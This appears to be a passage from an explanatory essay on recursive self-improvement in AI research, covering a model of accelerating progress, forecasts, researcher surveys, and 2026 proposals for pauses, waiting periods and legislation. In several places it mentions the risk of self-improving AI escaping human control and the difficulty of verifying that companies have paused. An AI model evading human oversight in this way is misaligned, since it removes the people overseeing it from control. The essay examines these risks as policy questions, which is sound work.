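*q* depends on how much more work the next doubling needs and how much faster the last one made research. Suppose each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each also makes research three times as fast, *q* is 1.5/3, or 0.5, and progress explodes. If each makes research only 1.25 times as fast, *q* is 1.5/1.25, or 1.2, and progress slows. AI speeds up research in both cases, so we couldn't tell which case we are in just from proof that AI has made Anthropic's research faster. Someone would have to measure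 several doublings in a row.

The explosive case can't continue forever. When *q* is 0.5, the tenth doubling takes about 17 hours, which is far too short for a company to train and test a large model. If each doubling also requires a month of experiments that can't be sped up, ten doublings take 34 months instead of 24. The pace then settles at about one doubling a month, which would still increase capability about 4,000-fold every year.

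### What could limit it

Even in the most extreme future Anthropic describes, where AI systems do all the research, computing power would limit their speed unless they kept finding ways to get more from the same chips. Anthropic lists chip production and electricity grids among the things that might stall progress.

Research judgement may be another limit. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods might never produce it. But it points out that models once couldn't explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and later became good at both, and thinks research judgement may improve in the same way. This comparison is a bit optimistic. A developer can check in seconds whether a model has understood a joke, but may need months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so research judgement is much harder to train.

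Diminishing returns would raise *q*. Cotra points out that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, while faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. If it stopped growing, Anthropic would gradually slow down again, even though its researchers would still be far more productive than before.

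Slow experiments matter most outside AI companies. In many fields, even the best experts have to see the result of one trial before they can design the next. Anthropic says more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Some participants in Toner's workshop thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others thought such an AI would need costly data from each new field, which would give governments time to respond.

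### What people expect

In June, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because chips are scarce or because judgement can't be trained. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results, so that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thought a stall was unlikely because none of the trends it measured had begun to flatten. It thought its evidence pointed to the second future, but it considered full self-improvement plausible.

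In May, Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The June paper he wrote with Favaro gives no probability.

Cotra's forecast is more dramatic but also more conditional. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, within a year. That compounding is the fifth premise again. If progress instead doubled in speed and stayed there, the next year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is a lot but far from an explosion. METR also thought the true value of its estimate could be as low as 1.3.

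AI researchers disagree too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the models best at coding and research for their own use, out of public view.

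The 20 out of 25 came from a selected group, not a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them because they had published on the subject or another participant had recommended them. People who think the idea is silly probably had less reason to spend an hour discussing it.

One participant from a leading company went almost directly from the first premise to the fourth, arguing that an excellent coding model is most of the way to being an excellent AI researcher. The participant allowed for "a little bit of actual work" in between, but the gap now looks larger. In 2026, agents had little trouble with the code in research projects but still produced bad research.

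Sceptics often doubt the motives behind the argument as well as its logic. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June paper. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls self-improvement "another speculative concept" and the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, adding that "'boom' is the key word here". He notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares and had redacted METR's most useful evidence.

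Salvaggio is right that outsiders can't check much of the case. But he says Anthropic commissioned METR's report, which makes it sound like paid work, and METR took no payment. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, which is a good objection to the name because people still choose the goals and buy the chips. But the loop doesn't need a self. It could run through a whole company, with people and AI building models that make the company faster.

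### Why new evidence may not settle it

Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. They describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and the gain in productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then 100-fold and beyond.
- **Fizzle:** AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each gain in capability requires too much extra effort, and progress levels off early.
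- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns to do some of the work, and that work limits the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, people find that further progress needs something new that AI can't do yet.

All four predict that AI will write more and more of the code, so we can't use a rise from 80% to 90% to judge which is right. Someone who expects an explosion can treat the rise as progress towards full automation, while someone who expects a plateau can answer that companies automated code first because it is unusually easy to specify and check, unlike the remaining work.

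Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side took it as a sign of limited intelligence, while the other blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

Some evidence would still help. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly models move from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, and finally setting strategy. They also suggest checking whether human researchers keep taking on new kinds of work, as the expanding-pie picture predicts. But models may show little progress on strategy until shortly before full automation, which would leave governments almost no time to act.

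### A pause that others can check

Because of this uncertainty, most proposals in 2026 were about being able to slow down if necessary. In its June paper, Anthropic asked for the option to pause, although Fortune described the paper as urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

Anthropic thinks this would take an agreement between several companies in several countries, with rules for what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each company would also need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic compares this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missiles, and notes that such systems took decades to build.

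Verification would be harder for AI. A country can't easily hide a missile silo, but a training run happens inside a data centre, on chips that can also serve customers. An inspector could count the chips to work out how much computing a company could do, but not what it was doing. Companies would also have a very large incentive to cheat, since one that secretly continued could take the lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose each of two companies most wants to continue while the other stops, and least wants to stop while the other continues. Both would rather stop together than race, but each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so they race. If each can see what the other is doing, it can promise to stop only for as long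 as the other does, which makes stopping much safer.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies supported this idea in July. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

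The signers know the technology well, and many would lose money if it slowed down, so their worry deserves attention. But the statement doesn't call for a slowdown or commit any company to one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it and added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the general idea, saying the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

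In late September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The next day, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill, with criminal penalties, to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

### Waiting periods

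In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from models that weak. He considered today's models worth studying, and argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

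Amodei (2026) was more specific in his 30 November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead he proposed a legal speed limit under which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it.

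Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the proposal on itself. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Like an experiment that nobody can speed up, a waiting period adds a fixed time to every step of the loop. If each of the ten doublings in the earlier example needed a new model, and research stopped during each wait, 14-day waits would add less than five months in total and 75-day waits about two years. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter.

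In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate these delays. The 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the acceleration, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would slow progress by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

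Lifland's figures are very uncertain, and his estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day offer is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car instead of slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed and China was determined to race.

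The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up while American companies waited. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and can steal American methods. American companies would then lose less of their lead by waiting, but they would still lose some, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

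### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the bill closest to these proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

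Under the draft, CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI testing, could require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a frontier model. It could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models but don't address self-improvement in this way.

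A limit on capability growth would be difficult to enforce. METR had months of access to Anthropic, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how the benchmark scale worked. A company accused of breaking the limit could choose the assumption that cleared it. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check. A California bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

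Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is timing. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If capability doubled in 12 months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the main rules would take effect just after the second doubling, and all the remaining doublings would happen within the next six months. If progress is slowing, 18 months is a reasonable time for companies and the regulator to prepare.

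### The charge that Anthropic warns while racing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses safety as a brand, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and the share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

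The signers disagree about AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links Verdon to e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. The signers can still agree that Anthropic is inconsistent, but that isn't evidence that self-improvement is near or dangerous.

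The lobbying charge has some independent support. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to block a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a law under which the government could block models and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic can partly answer the charge by lobbying for that law as hard as it did for its own draft.

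In June, Anthropic had answered the charge that it was racing. It said that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less alone, because its pause would change who leads without creating the wider agreement that is missing. Amodei adds that Anthropic's safety practices spread to its rivals, for example when people choose to work at Anthropic because of them, and that they spread better when Anthropic is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

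Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to copy both its safety practices and its speed. If those practices are far from good enough, as he believes, copying them does not make up for the added speed. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still spread good practices, though less effectively, which weakens the case for leading.

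Anthropic's reply is strongest against the demand that it stop alone. If its closest rival is two months behind, stopping would delay the most advanced AI by about two months, plus whatever time the rival saves because of Anthropic's published work and the pressure of competing with it. But a company can also slow down without stopping, as Anthropic accepted in November when it adopted the 14-day wait without requiring its rivals to do the same.
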